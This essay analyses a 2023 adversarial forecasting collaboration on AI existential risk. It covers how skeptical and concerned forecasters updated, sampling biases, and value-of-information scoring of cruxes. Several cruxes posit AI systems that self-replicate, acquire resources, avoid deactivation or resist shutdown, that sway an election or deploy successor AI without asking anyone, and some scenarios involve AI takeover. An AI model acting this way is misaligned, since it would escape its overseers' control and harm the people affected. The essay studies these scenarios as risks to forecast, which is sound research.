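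Rosenberg and colleagues attribute all three changes to the policy response, not to arguments in the project. This is less clear for the third participant, who may have thought harder because of eight weeks of discussing AI risk. The changes also raise a small problem for the method. When the researchers asked about particular policies as possible cruxes, concerned participants often said that seeing them adopted wouldn't change their estimates much, yet some estimates fell when governments had only started paying attention.

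Of the other three, one gave no reason. Another found evidence that earlier human species had fared less badly after *Homo sapiens* appeared than they had thought. The third, who went from 65% to 55%, was the only concerned participant to credit the project directly. They said the forum and the flash forecasts had led them to give more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people don't immediately die out, and they put about 10% on a takeover of that kind. This was the largest change that anyone in the concerned camp credited to the discussion, but it was not really reassuring, because much of the probability moved to an outcome that fell outside the question and that most people would still call a disaster.

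The skeptics' reasons were more varied. One raised their forecast after realizing that an economic collapse this century could count under the definition even if extinction came much later. They then lowered it a little after working out that world output below $1 trillion would mean at least 85% of people had died. The worries of people who helped build the technology, such as Geoffrey Hinton, had also influenced this participant. The alarm of spring 2023 therefore raised a skeptic's forecast, while the response to it lowered the forecasts of some concerned participants, so the camps could move closer together without either persuading the other.

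Another skeptic doubled their forecast because most people's were higher, explaining, "Wisdom of the crowds," but still ended below where they had started. A third became more worried about AI systems seeking power after discussing it with someone and learning that this person's estimate was higher than expected. They later lowered their forecast because they expected regulation to slow the technology, and finished at 2%, down from 3% at the start.

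One skeptic started with a forecast of one in a hundred million. On a call, this participant asked how likely it was that events in the next seven years would change their forecast. They thought the chance was about even, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. But a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so the current forecast was too low. The participant raised it tenfold. They later raised it tenfold again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

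There was no comparison group that followed the same news without meeting its opponents, so nobody can say how much of the movement the project caused. Judging by the reasons participants gave, it seems to have caused a small part.

### How much of the gap closed

The gap between the medians narrowed by about 20%, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. Even a large proportional change in the skeptics' median would have had little effect on this measure. If their median had risen tenfold, to 1%, while the concerned group's stayed at 25%, the gap would have closed by less than 4%.

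The gap can also be measured in *log-odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The camps' starting forecasts of 25% and 0.10% correspond to odds of 1 to 3 and 1 to 999, or log-odds of −1.10 and −6.91, which are 5.81 apart. Their final forecasts were 5.34 apart, so on this scale the gap closed by only about 8%. Nearly two-fifths of that change came from the skeptics.

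Log-odds are a good scale for measuring whether people were persuaded because, under Bayes' rule, new evidence should multiply a person's odds by a factor that depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen. If both camps see something that they agree is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, the skeptic should go from 0.10% to 0.20%, and the concerned participant from 25% to 40%. They have drawn the same lesson from the same evidence, and the gap between them is unchanged in log-odds, but in percentage points it has widened from 24.9 to 39.8. A gap in log-odds closes only if the two camps learn different things or interpret the same thing differently.

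Over two months of discussion, the odds implied by the concerned group's median forecast fell by a quarter, and those implied by the skeptics' median rose by a fifth. Both changes are small for that amount of time.

Percentage points are still the better measure for estimating expected losses, since a fall from 25% to 20% removes a fifth of the expected deaths and a rise from 0.10% to 0.12% adds almost none. Log-odds can also exaggerate changes between tiny probabilities. Apart from the corrected typing error, the largest log-odds change in the exercise was the skeptic's increase from one in a hundred million to one in a million.

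The choice between percentage points and log-odds can even reverse a comparison. The organisers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the medians were 32% for the concerned and 1% for the skeptics. The camps were further apart on this question than on existential catastrophe in percentage points (31 against about 20), but closer in log-odds (3.84 against 5.34). Moving to the milder event narrowed the log-odds gap about three times as much as eight weeks of discussion did.

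On the same scale, the gap between AI experts and superforecasters over extinction narrowed by about 18% in the 2022 tournament, from 2.54 to 2.09, although it roughly halved in percentage points. The decrease of 0.45 was close to the 0.47 in 2023, but this may be a coincidence, because the two exercises asked slightly different questions of differently chosen people. Still, the moderators, calls and smaller group in 2023 did not produce noticeably more agreement than the tournament.

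## Who was put in each camp and who stayed

The significance of this lack of agreement depends partly on who took part. The organisers grouped people by profession in 2022 and by opinion in 2023.

All eleven skeptics came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Rosenberg and colleagues picked people who had written good explanations and worked well with others, based on their own impressions and those of other participants.

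The researchers had no earlier forecasts to help them choose the concerned camp. They first asked for suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Then they looked more widely for respected AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, such as people at the research organisations Epoch and Rethink Priorities. All eleven counted as domain experts, though several also had strong public records of forecasting short-range events.

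The 1% limit applied to extinction forecasts that the skeptics had already given, while the 10% limit applied to the researchers' guesses about what people would say about existential catastrophe, which also includes a permanent collapse. Neither limit sorted people perfectly. In their first forecasts for the project, two skeptics gave 3% and 1.5%, and three concerned participants gave 10%, 9% and 4%. The most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant started at 3% and 4% and finished at 2% and 2.4%.

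### Profession and opinion

The 2023 study had no concerned superforecasters and only two skeptical domain experts. Opinion about AI and type of expertise were therefore almost completely confounded, meaning they overlapped so closely that it is hard to tell which one is responsible for a difference between the camps.

This affects what the study can tell us about why the camps disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues found that skeptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes, while concerned participants were readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. They treat this as a difference in worldview. But forecasting tournaments reward people who start from historical rates, so superforecasters who worry about AI may have the same habit. They also noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question, met deadlines more often and answered emails more readily, and suggest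 that skeptics may be more conscientious. It is hard to become a superforecaster without being conscientious, so the difference may have nothing to do with AI.

In the 2022 data, people in the same profession gave very different estimates of the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an analysis of whether the benefits of science outweigh its dangers, compares tournament participants who were good and bad at predicting other people's forecasts. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4% and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. These differences are much larger than the sixfold difference between the two professions' medians, and the worst fifth of superforecasters gave a higher estimate than the median expert. The researchers could probably have found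 worried superforecasters and unworried experts among the people they already knew.

The tournament's short-run results don't show that either profession forecasts better, so they don't help in deciding which camp to believe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

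### The missing middle

The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%. Someone with that view would have been too worried for the skeptical camp and probably not worried enough for the concerned one. Only one of the 22 participants started with an estimate between 3% and 9%.

The 2023 collaboration recruited people because they disagreed, so its numbers don't show how far apart forecasters and AI experts are in general. The two camps' final medians, 20% and 0.12%, differ by a factor of about 170, whereas the experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction in 2022 differed by a factor of eight. Part of the increase comes from the change of question, but much of it must come from the recruitment.

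Leaving out the middle also makes other differences look more closely tied to opinions about catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Across the 22 participants, the correlation between this forecast and the forecast of catastrophe was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A correlation is higher when the scatter around the line is small relative to the total spread of the data. Recruiting mostly from the two ends increases the spread but not the scatter, so it raises the correlation. The figure would probably be lower in a group that included people in the middle.

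People in the middle might also have been useful in the discussions. Someone who put the risk at 3% presumably accepts some of each side's arguments, and could explain which ones and where they stop agreeing.

### The funder's referrals and the skeptics' history

Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had a position in the dispute, and its staff played an unusually large part in the work. They recommended or approved domain experts for the concerned camp, suggested reading for the skeptics and provided one of the speakers. In the main question, a catastrophe would count as caused by AI only if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that it would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. Forecasters were meant to imagine this panel, since nobody expects one to meet after an extinction.

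Asking the funder for names made sense because some readers of the tournament's results had complained that the experts couldn't make a compelling case for AI risk, and people who spend money on reducing that risk should know who can. The eleven concerned participants' estimates ranged from 4% to 65%, so the referrals didn't produce a group with a single view.

People who find each other through a funder often read the same essays and discuss them with the same colleagues, so eleven of their estimates are weaker evidence than eleven from people who reached their views separately. Worries that are common outside the network may also have had no advocate in the group. Whether some participants had a professional stake in the answer is a separate question.

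The skeptics were selected differently. They had already spent four months in a tournament that offered prizes for persuasion, and the researchers invited them because their forecasts were below 1%. The researchers would presumably not have invited a superforecaster who had been persuaded during the tournament to go up to 3%. This favored people who are hard to persuade, so it is less surprising that the skeptics moved so little in 2023. The effect was probably small, since the superforecasters' median fell slightly during the tournament, which suggests that few of them had become much more worried.

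### Regression to the mean

Recruiting people with extreme forecasts can also make them look more persuadable than they are. A person's forecast varies somewhat from day to day, even when their opinion doesn't change. Some people chosen for unusually high or low forecasts will have given them partly by chance, and they will tend to give less extreme ones the next time, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

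In an invented example, nine people have settled views about the chance of some disaster. Three think it is 9%, three think it is 15% and three think it is 21%. Whenever someone asks them, one person in each trio answers six points below their settled view, one gives that view exactly and one answers six points above it. A researcher puts everybody who answers 9% or less into a low camp and everybody who answers 21% or more into a high camp.

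| | First answers | Settled views |
|---|---|---|
| Low camp | 3%, 9%, 9% (average 7%) | 9%, 9%, 15% (average 11%) |
| High camp | 21%, 21%, 27% (average 23%) | 15%, 21%, 21% (average 19%) |

The camps' first answers are 16 points apart on average, while their settled views are eight points apart. If the researcher asks again a few weeks later and the errors are random, the average answers should be close to the settled views, so the gap would roughly halve without anyone changing their mind.

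Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend a lot on accidental factors. One skeptic in the 2023 study worked through a series of questions by Joe Carlsmith that break the risk into steps, and got a probability about a hundredth of the one they had already given for much the same event. They explained that they had been "hedging up", partly because they disliked forecasting 0%, and halved their forecast from 0.2% to 0.1%.

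In the 2023 study, the researchers chose the skeptics by their 2022 forecasts but measured changes from a new forecast in April, at the start of the project, so most of the regression to the mean should have happened before they began measuring. The two skeptics who started above 1% may be examples of this regression, though the broader question and the AI news of the intervening months could also explain their answers. Some regression may remain, because a person who remembered their 2022 number and repeated it in April would have repeated the error in it, and might have corrected it only later.

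In the concerned camp, the two people with the highest starting forecasts account for 40 of the 55 points by which the camp's forecasts fell. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary changes of mind, because those two had the furthest to fall. Regression also makes camps appear to converge, so it can't explain why the two camps barely converged.

### Who left, who worked less and who skipped questions

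More experts than superforecasters dropped out of the 2022 tournament. Participation also fell as it went on, and Damien Laird, a participant who wrote a critical account of it, noticed fewer comments and chat messages. The superforecasters and experts met only in the later stages, so the people who heard the other group's arguments were fewer and more committed than those who had signed up. One participant who found parts of the tournament tedious stayed because they felt committed, believed in forecasting and wanted the money.

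Dropouts can change a median even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five experts give estimates of 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, for a median of 6%. If the two most worried leave, the median falls to 3%, which happens to match the fall in the AI experts' median during the tournament. If the two least worried leave, it rises to 10%. Losing two people out of five is a lot, but smaller losses would move the median less, in the same directions.

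The experts' apparent movement towards the superforecasters is too large if worried experts left early, and too small if unworried ones did. Everyone gave a forecast before any discussion, so those who left can be compared with those who stayed. Applicants' views on existential risk may provide another check, because *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* asked about these before people joined.

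The main difference between the groups in 2023 was the time they spent. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, partly because the skeptics had extra reading and question sessions, but also because they chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations. If more discussion makes people more willing to change their views, the concerned participants' shorter hours would make them seem more stubborn than they were. But more time might not have changed their views, since someone who studies AI risk for a living may not learn much from another 50 hours of discussing it. The finding that people barely changed their forecasts is therefore more convincing for the skeptics, who spent long enough that a good argument could have persuaded them.

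Unanswered questions were a bigger problem. With 37 possible cruxes and 22 participants, the researchers could have received 814 sets of forecasts, one for each person and crux, but about a fifth were missing, leaving 647. All 22 people answered the in-depth questions about dangerous AI abilities and economic growth. The other 35 questions were missing an average of nearly five answers each, mostly from the concerned camp.

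With only six or so answers, a camp's median depends heavily on who answered. On a question about evidence of misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, the concerned camp's median answers were a 40% chance that such evidence would appear, a 20% chance of catastrophe if it did and a 12% chance if it didn't. These imply an overall chance of 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 12%, or about 15%, well below the camp's overall median of 20% to 25%. The camp's less worried members may have been the ones who answered, though medians, unlike one person's forecasts, don't have to be consistent with each other.

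Rosenberg and colleagues also removed 13 of the 647 sets. Six were logically impossible even after the researchers had asked for corrections, and seven implied that catastrophe was either impossible or certain if the crux didn't happen, which the researchers took to be mistakes. A set would be logically impossible if, for example, a skeptic put catastrophe at 0.1%, gave some event a 5% chance, and said catastrophe would be 5% likely if it happened, because that route alone contributes 0.25%. People make this error when they overstate how likely or how important a crux is, so removing their answers may make a question look less important than they thought it was. Four of the 13 sets were about one question, whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI by 2030, which was still the most informative question for the skeptics.

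### Other ways to divide people

Many skeptics didn't think of themselves as skeptical. One, Blake, said, "I consider that I'm risk concerned," and thought he was in the skeptic camp only because of a number. Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity. If the researchers had sorted people by how urgently they thought governments should act, some skeptics might have been in the concerned camp.

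The skeptics also differed widely among themselves, with final forecasts ranging from one in a million to 2%. That range spans 9.9 in log-odds, compared with 5.3 between the two camps' medians. The concerned participants disagreed about how AI would become dangerous. When the researchers asked them to assume very fast economic growth, six became less worried and five more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they were probably measuring many sets of views rather than two.

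Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue more broadly against dividing people into two camps. They start from a familiar stereotype in which "Ethics" cares about present harms such as discrimination and "Alignment" cares about losing control of powerful AI. They argue that the two camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out many people, including open-source developers, security professionals and enthusiasts for faster progress. They also list questions that cut across the divide, such as whether AI companies have too much power and whether recent systems are a real advance. Their evidence comes from published arguments, so it can't show how many people hold each combination of views.

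A person who fits the "Ethics" stereotype would usually fall into the skeptical camp in a study like the 2023 one, because they think AI is very unlikely to escape human control. But they would have little in common with the superforecasters who filled that camp. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, slightly above the concerned camp's 88%. The study is therefore weak evidence about people who think AI is mostly hype, or about those who consider extinction a distraction from existing harms.

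*Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the arguments that optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast about existential risk, jobs and human relationships. It divides people by topic, so someone can be an optimist about extinction and a pessimist about work. It covers only what people chose to say in public, and podcast guests are not a random sample.

The choice of people may even affect what the disagreement seems to be about. *Why They Disagree* concludes that the two sides differ in their forecasts and their understanding of cause and effect more than in their morals, and says the 2023 study suggests the same. Bristow and colleagues agree that the likelihood of uncontrollable AI is a root of the dispute, but they also see a difference in values, between protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and helping those who are already worst off. The 2023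 study was unlikely to find much of this difference in values, because it asked both camps about a probability and recruited few people, if any, from the "Ethics" side.

### What a better sample would need

A better study would include worried and unworried people from both professions, along with some whose estimates fall between 1% and 10%. If the unworried AI researchers reasoned like the skeptical superforecasters, that would suggest the difference in reasoning is tied to views on AI risk. If they reasoned like the worried AI researchers, that would suggest professional training matters more. The study would also need to recruit people through several unconnected routes and record who declined.

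Everyone would answer the same forecasting questions at least twice before meeting an opponent, to show how much forecasts change without that contact. People who left would be asked for a final forecast, and the analysis would compare each person's forecast with their own earlier one. It would also help if both camps put in similar hours. Paying people for finishing each round of questions, as well as by the hour, might encourage this.

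The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, an online collection of the study's code and data, lists each participant's crux forecasts under an alias. Anyone can ignore the camp labels and regroup participants by their probability of catastrophe, or by whether a particular event would make them more or less worried. But neither regrouping the same 22 participants nor resampling them to see how much the results depend on chance can make up for the people who were never recruited.

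A larger sample would be expensive. Five groups of eleven, one for each combination of profession and opinion and one for people with middling opinions, would need 55 people. At 40 hours each, they would work 2,200 hours, compared with very roughly 1,200 in 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues are instead considering using fewer participants who get on particularly well and giving them researchers to help. That might produce better cruxes, because two people who understand their disagreement are enough to come up with a good question. It would be a poor way to find out how easily AI researchers or forecasters in general change their minds, since the participants would be even less typical than those in 2023.

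## How a crux is scored

Two people can wrongly agree that a question is important if neither has worked out what they would believe after hearing the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore scored each candidate crux in two ways. *Value of information* (VOI) measures how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate of U. *Value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much the answer is expected to shrink or widen the gap between two people's estimates.

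### From an idea to four numbers

Each forecaster spent about an hour on each of the four in-depth questions. Three were more careful versions of ten-minute flash questions, and the fourth was about very rapid economic growth before 2070.

Most of the work was deciding what would count as a yes. One in-depth question was whether the evaluation group METR (then called ARC Evals), or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The models would have to show these abilities in the real world or a close simulation, and evaluators would judge by their own standards whether the models did so effectively. If evaluators disagreed, a panel would work out what most of them thought.

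The researchers calculated, or *imputed*, P(U|¬C) from each forecaster's other three numbers:

P(U|¬C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Suppose Alice gives U a 20% probability, thinks C has a 35% chance of happening, and would raise her probability of U to 28% if C happened. Then she must lower it to 15.7% if C doesn't happen.

Imputation saves every forecaster a question, and it exposes logically impossible answers, because they make P(U|¬C) negative.

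Smaller errors are harder to catch. If Alice thinks C is 80% likely and has no bearing on U, she should give 20% for P(U|C), and the formula will also return 20% for P(U|¬C). If she types 22%, it returns 12%. If she rounds up to 25%, it returns 0%, which implies that catastrophe is impossible unless C happens. In general, each point of error in P(U|C) shifts P(U|¬C) by P(C)/(1 − P(C)) points in the opposite direction. That is four points when C is 80% likely and a ninth of a point when C is 10% likely.

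The researchers threw out seven sets of answers for implying 0% or 100%, and some of these may therefore have come from rounding rather than confusion. The 22% answer would have passed every check. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that some of the sets they kept may be coherent only by accident, since even a "dart-throwing chimp" would sometimes give coherent answers.

### Value of information

VOI starts from the *log score*, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. In base-10 logarithms, which the researchers used, someone who says 20% scores −0.70 if the event happens and −0.10 if it doesn't. The average penalty that a forecaster expects, given their own probability *p*, is called *entropy*:

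H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. It is zero for someone who is sure, and highest at 50%. VOI is the amount by which a person expects the answer to C to reduce it:

VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(¬C) × H(P(U|¬C))]

Alice's entropy is 0.2173 now. It would be 0.2575 if C happened and 0.1887 if it didn't, and weighting those by 35% and 65% gives 0.2128. The VOI is the difference, 0.0045.

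That number is hard to interpret without a scale, so the researchers divided it by the largest VOI possible for the same person. The best possible question would settle U and leave no entropy, so the maximum is H(P(U)). Alice's crux scores 0.0045/0.2173, or 2.08% of the maximum. This was about as good as some of the better cruxes for the concerned camp.

One detail of the example looks odd. If C happens, Alice's entropy goes up, because 28% is closer to 50% than 20% is. She has learned something and become less certain. For this reason it is often easier to measure how far she has moved, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between her new probability and her old one:

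KL = new × log(new/old) + (1 − new) × log[(1 − new)/(1 − old)]

This is never negative. It is 0.0080 if C happens and 0.0027 if it doesn't, and the weighted average is again 0.0045. The two calculations always have the same weighted average, but they can differ a lot in either case.

The distinction matters for measuring VOI after the fact, because a crux resolves only one way and nobody sees what people would have believed if it had resolved the other way. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, handle this by averaging over many questions. They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, had AI models write a crux for each, and compared the market price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved with the price in the 24 hours after. The average divergence between the two prices estimates the average VOI, because across enough questions, cruxes should resolve yes or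 no about as often as their probabilities imply.

Their method measures how people responded to news, whereas the 2023 figures depend on participants correctly predicting their own reactions. But prices also move for unrelated reasons, and the best models' cruxes only narrowly beat a baseline of random timing. The method would also be hard to apply to U, since a market on human extinction couldn't pay its winners.

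### Value of discrimination

To score a crux for a pair of people, one first needs a measure of how far apart they are. The researchers added together two amounts: what the first person would gain in log score by adopting the second's probability if the second were right, and the reverse. These are two divergences, and their sum simplifies to

D(a, b) = (a − b) × log[odds of a / odds of b]

so it combines the gap in probability with the gap in log-odds. VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected once the crux resolves. If it is positive the crux is *convergent*, and if it is negative the crux is *divergent*.

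The researchers' worked example is the METR question for Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned camp.

| | Blake's P(U) | Yael's P(U) | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. The researchers combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. Blake's odds are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460, so the combined odds are 0.285, or a probability of 22.17%. The expected disagreement is then 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is 0.026 (5.35%) lower than the original 0.493.

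Rosenberg and colleagues also report this as a narrowing from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. That seems to be a mistake, because 21.48 is 22.7 reduced by 5.35%, and the 5.35% belongs to the other scale. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives 21.7 points, a fall of about one point, or 4.6%. The difference matters little for this pair, but the two scales can diverge further for others.

The compromise probability has a larger effect. At Blake's 15%, the expected disagreement falls by almost 10%. At Yael's 31.5%, it rises very slightly. Yael's two conditional forecasts must average 22.9% when weighted by Yael's own probabilities, and Blake's estimate hardly changes whatever the evaluators find, so Yael has no reason to expect the gap to close. All the convergence in this example comes from using a probability for the finding that is lower than Yael's. The 5.35% is what a hypothetical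 third person would expect if they shared neither Blake's nor Yael's view of what the evaluators will find.

Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated each camp's VOI with the other camp's P(C), to see how much one side expected the other to learn. On the METR question, the skeptics' median VOI was 0.00000076 with their own probabilities and about 0.00009 with the concerned camp's, which moved the question from eighth to second in their ranking. A change that large suggests the two sides could make a bet.

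### What the scores depend on

A second question for Alice is about an alarming event that has a 1% chance of happening and would raise her estimate from 20% to 80%.

| | Ordinary crux | Red flag |
|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 35% | 1% |
| P(U\|C) | 28% | 80% |
| P(U\|¬C) | 15.7% | 19.4% |
| VOI | 0.0045 | 0.0037 |
| Expected change in P(U), in points | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.6 | 16 |

The red flag, an event that would convince Alice that catastrophe is probable, scores slightly lower on VOI than a question that would move her estimate by eight points. If the red flag had a one in a thousand chance of happening, its VOI would drop to about 0.0004. The *likelihood ratio* in the last row is how many times more probable the event is if U is going to happen than if it isn't. It doesn't account for how probable the event is overall, so the red flag ranks far ahead on this measure, even though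 it ranks far behind on the average change in Alice's estimate. As Dai and colleagues point out, such measures aren't interchangeable and can rank the same questions differently.

VOI suits a researcher who can follow only a few questions and wants to learn something from them by 2030. It is a poor guide for a government deciding which alarms to install, because a useful alarm that rarely goes off, such as a smoke detector, would score badly. The researchers therefore listed red flags separately.

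VOI also shrinks towards zero for anyone whose P(U) is close to zero. The maximum VOI is 0.24 for someone at 25% and 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%. A person at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of their estimate ever rising above 1%. Dividing by the maximum corrects for most of this, but not all. If someone at 0.1% has a crux with the same 35% chance as Alice's, and it would raise their estimate by the same proportion, to 0.14%, their VOI is about 250 times smaller than hers. It is 0.5% of their maximum, a share still four times smaller than hers.

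Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms partly because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The logarithm alone doesn't produce that ranking, because the divergence for the move from 15% to 18% is about nine times larger. The smaller move scores higher only as a share of each person's maximum, at 4.9% against 0.8%, so much of the effect comes from the choice of denominator.

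The wording of a crux matters a good deal. The researchers asked twice whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second within three years of the first and about ten times as bad. Between the flash and in-depth rounds, they clarified that the harm had to come from AI acting autonomously or have been impossible without major advances in AI, and that falls in share prices didn't count. In the flash round, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate to 37% after such disasters. In the in-depth round the figure was 17%, lower than the 23% they gave for a world without the disasters.

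The median VOI was almost identical both times (0.00048 and 0.00049), because VOI ignores the direction of a change. The median VOD went from slightly positive to slightly negative. Some of this may reflect who answered and how long they thought rather than the wording, since people can change their minds after an hour's work.

Definitions can also unintentionally decide the answer. The growth question excluded output from AI systems outside human control. Stella, a concerned participant, noticed that a yes would therefore mean people had kept control of very powerful AI, which would have lowered her risk estimate from about 10% to 1%. On other questions, the two camps may have imagined different events. When asked about an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may think of one defying a government, while an unworried person may think of a test result that barely meets the criteria.

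A conditional forecast reflects both what an event would cause and what it would reveal. If the United States adopts strict rules on AI by 2030, the rules might make a catastrophe less likely, but their adoption might also show that AI had become alarming enough for Congress to act. Participants could read the question either way, and the researchers think, based on the discussions, that most considered both the effects of the rules and what their adoption would reveal. A forecaster who would be more worried after the rules passed may therefore still support them. Comparing policies would require a different question, about the effect of the rules with everything else held fixed.

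With 11 people in each camp, chance also affects the rankings. The researchers drew new groups of 11 from the originals many times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the medians each time. A few questions stayed near the top in all the samples. Below those, much of the skeptics' order was noise. For example, their sixth-ranked question, the in-depth one on US regulation, beat the next question in only about half the samples.

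### Conditional trees

The 2023 exercise relied on opponents to think of cruxes together. In a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also tried interviewing people one at a time. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each one changes the probability of those after it. In the paper's illustration, vaccination halves a person's chance of infection and later exposure multiplies it by 3.5, so a 4% chance falls to 2% and then rises to 7%.

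In their 2022 design paper, Karger and colleagues had proposed a simpler approach that used clusters of early warning signs. Each sign would correlate closely with the long-run outcome but not with the other signs, so that every one added something new. A tree also orders the signs by time.

The interviewers spoke to 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Then they asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an earlier date, usually 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee picked the best one and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. The interviewer then repeated the process for two later dates, each time assuming the earlier events. There was a $1,000 prize for anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

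Staff wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight skeptical superforecasters, all from the 2023 exercise, spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. For comparison, they also judged ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. As a share of maximum VOI, the interview questions that resolve by 2030 scored nine times higher on average than the popular ones (p = 0.025). Those that resolve later scored eleven times higher, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

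This is encouraging, though the popular questions were easy to beat, since people choose them out of interest and nobody wrote them to shed light on extinction. The averages also depend heavily on individuals. The 2030 question that scored highest with both superforecasters and experts was about AI systems cutting many people off from money, voting or the internet, and much of its score came from one participant who rated it very highly.

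The one-minute screening seems not to have worked very well either. As a check, the researchers kept a random question from the bottom half of the list, and the experts later ranked it second among those resolving by 2030. The process was also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. The interviewers noticed that people kept proposing dramatic, improbable events despite the 10% rule, and wished they had asked for P(C) during the conversation.

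Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux separately in 2023, and those scores can't be added up. If two events would nearly always happen together, learning about the second tells you little once you know about the first. Trees solve this problem. McCaslin and colleagues took four high-scoring questions and asked the superforecasters to estimate the probability of each of the 16 combinations of yes and no answers, and the probability of extinction given each combination. This was so laborious that they didn't ask the experts to do it.

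The public can now try an easier version. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) combines each of four of the best questions with the extinction question in a "conditional pair". Forecasters estimate the probability of extinction twice, once assuming the first question resolves yes and once assuming it resolves no, so neither estimate has to be imputed.

A list of shared questions may still fail to show how a person's beliefs fit together. The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using someone else's whole breakdown of the problem and filling in one's own probabilities, much as one of the 2023 skeptics did with Joe Carlsmith's.

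## The questions that would move each camp

None of the 37 candidate cruxes in the 2023 exercise would have moved both camps far. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by the median value of information (VOI) in each camp, and the camps' top fives for questions resolving by 2030 did not overlap. The skeptics expected to learn most from superforecasters' opinions, progress in lethal technology and AI systems seeking power in the real world. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know about *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

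The table gives median forecasts for nine of the questions as of spring 2023. The camps' starting medians for P(U) were 0.1% and 25%.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance of a yes (skeptics / concerned) | Skeptics' P(U) if yes / if no | Concerned camp's P(U) if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds dangerous autonomous abilities | 1% / 25% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32.4% |
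| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction to exist by 2100 | 20% / 40% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 25% / 25% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other, for at least a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 40% / 18.9% |
| An AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% / 2% | 1% / 0.1% | 20% / 20.9% |
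| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 2% / 23.8% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 10% / 80% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 21% / 21% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 2% / 43% | 0.5% / 0.1% | 26% / 19.8% |

Because these figures are medians, those in the same row may not be consistent with one another. For example, the concerned camp's figures for the alignment researchers imply an overall risk of about 27%.

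### Whether testers would find dangerous autonomy

The strongest convergent crux was the METR question, about AI models that can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, the flash or the in-depth version of this question would shrink their disagreement most. The next strongest, about an AI writing and deploying better AI-writing software without asking anyone, would do so for only seven pairs.

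Answering the question wouldn't bring the camps to agreement. If the answer is yes, most people in both camps would be more worried, and the gap in percentage points would grow for many pairs of skeptics and concerned participants. If the answer is no, the median skeptic, who already expected that, would stay at 0.1%. The median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 22.8%, after years of progress without an ability that the concerned camp had thought plausible. Since both camps consider a no more likely, most of the expected narrowing of the gap comes from that small drop.

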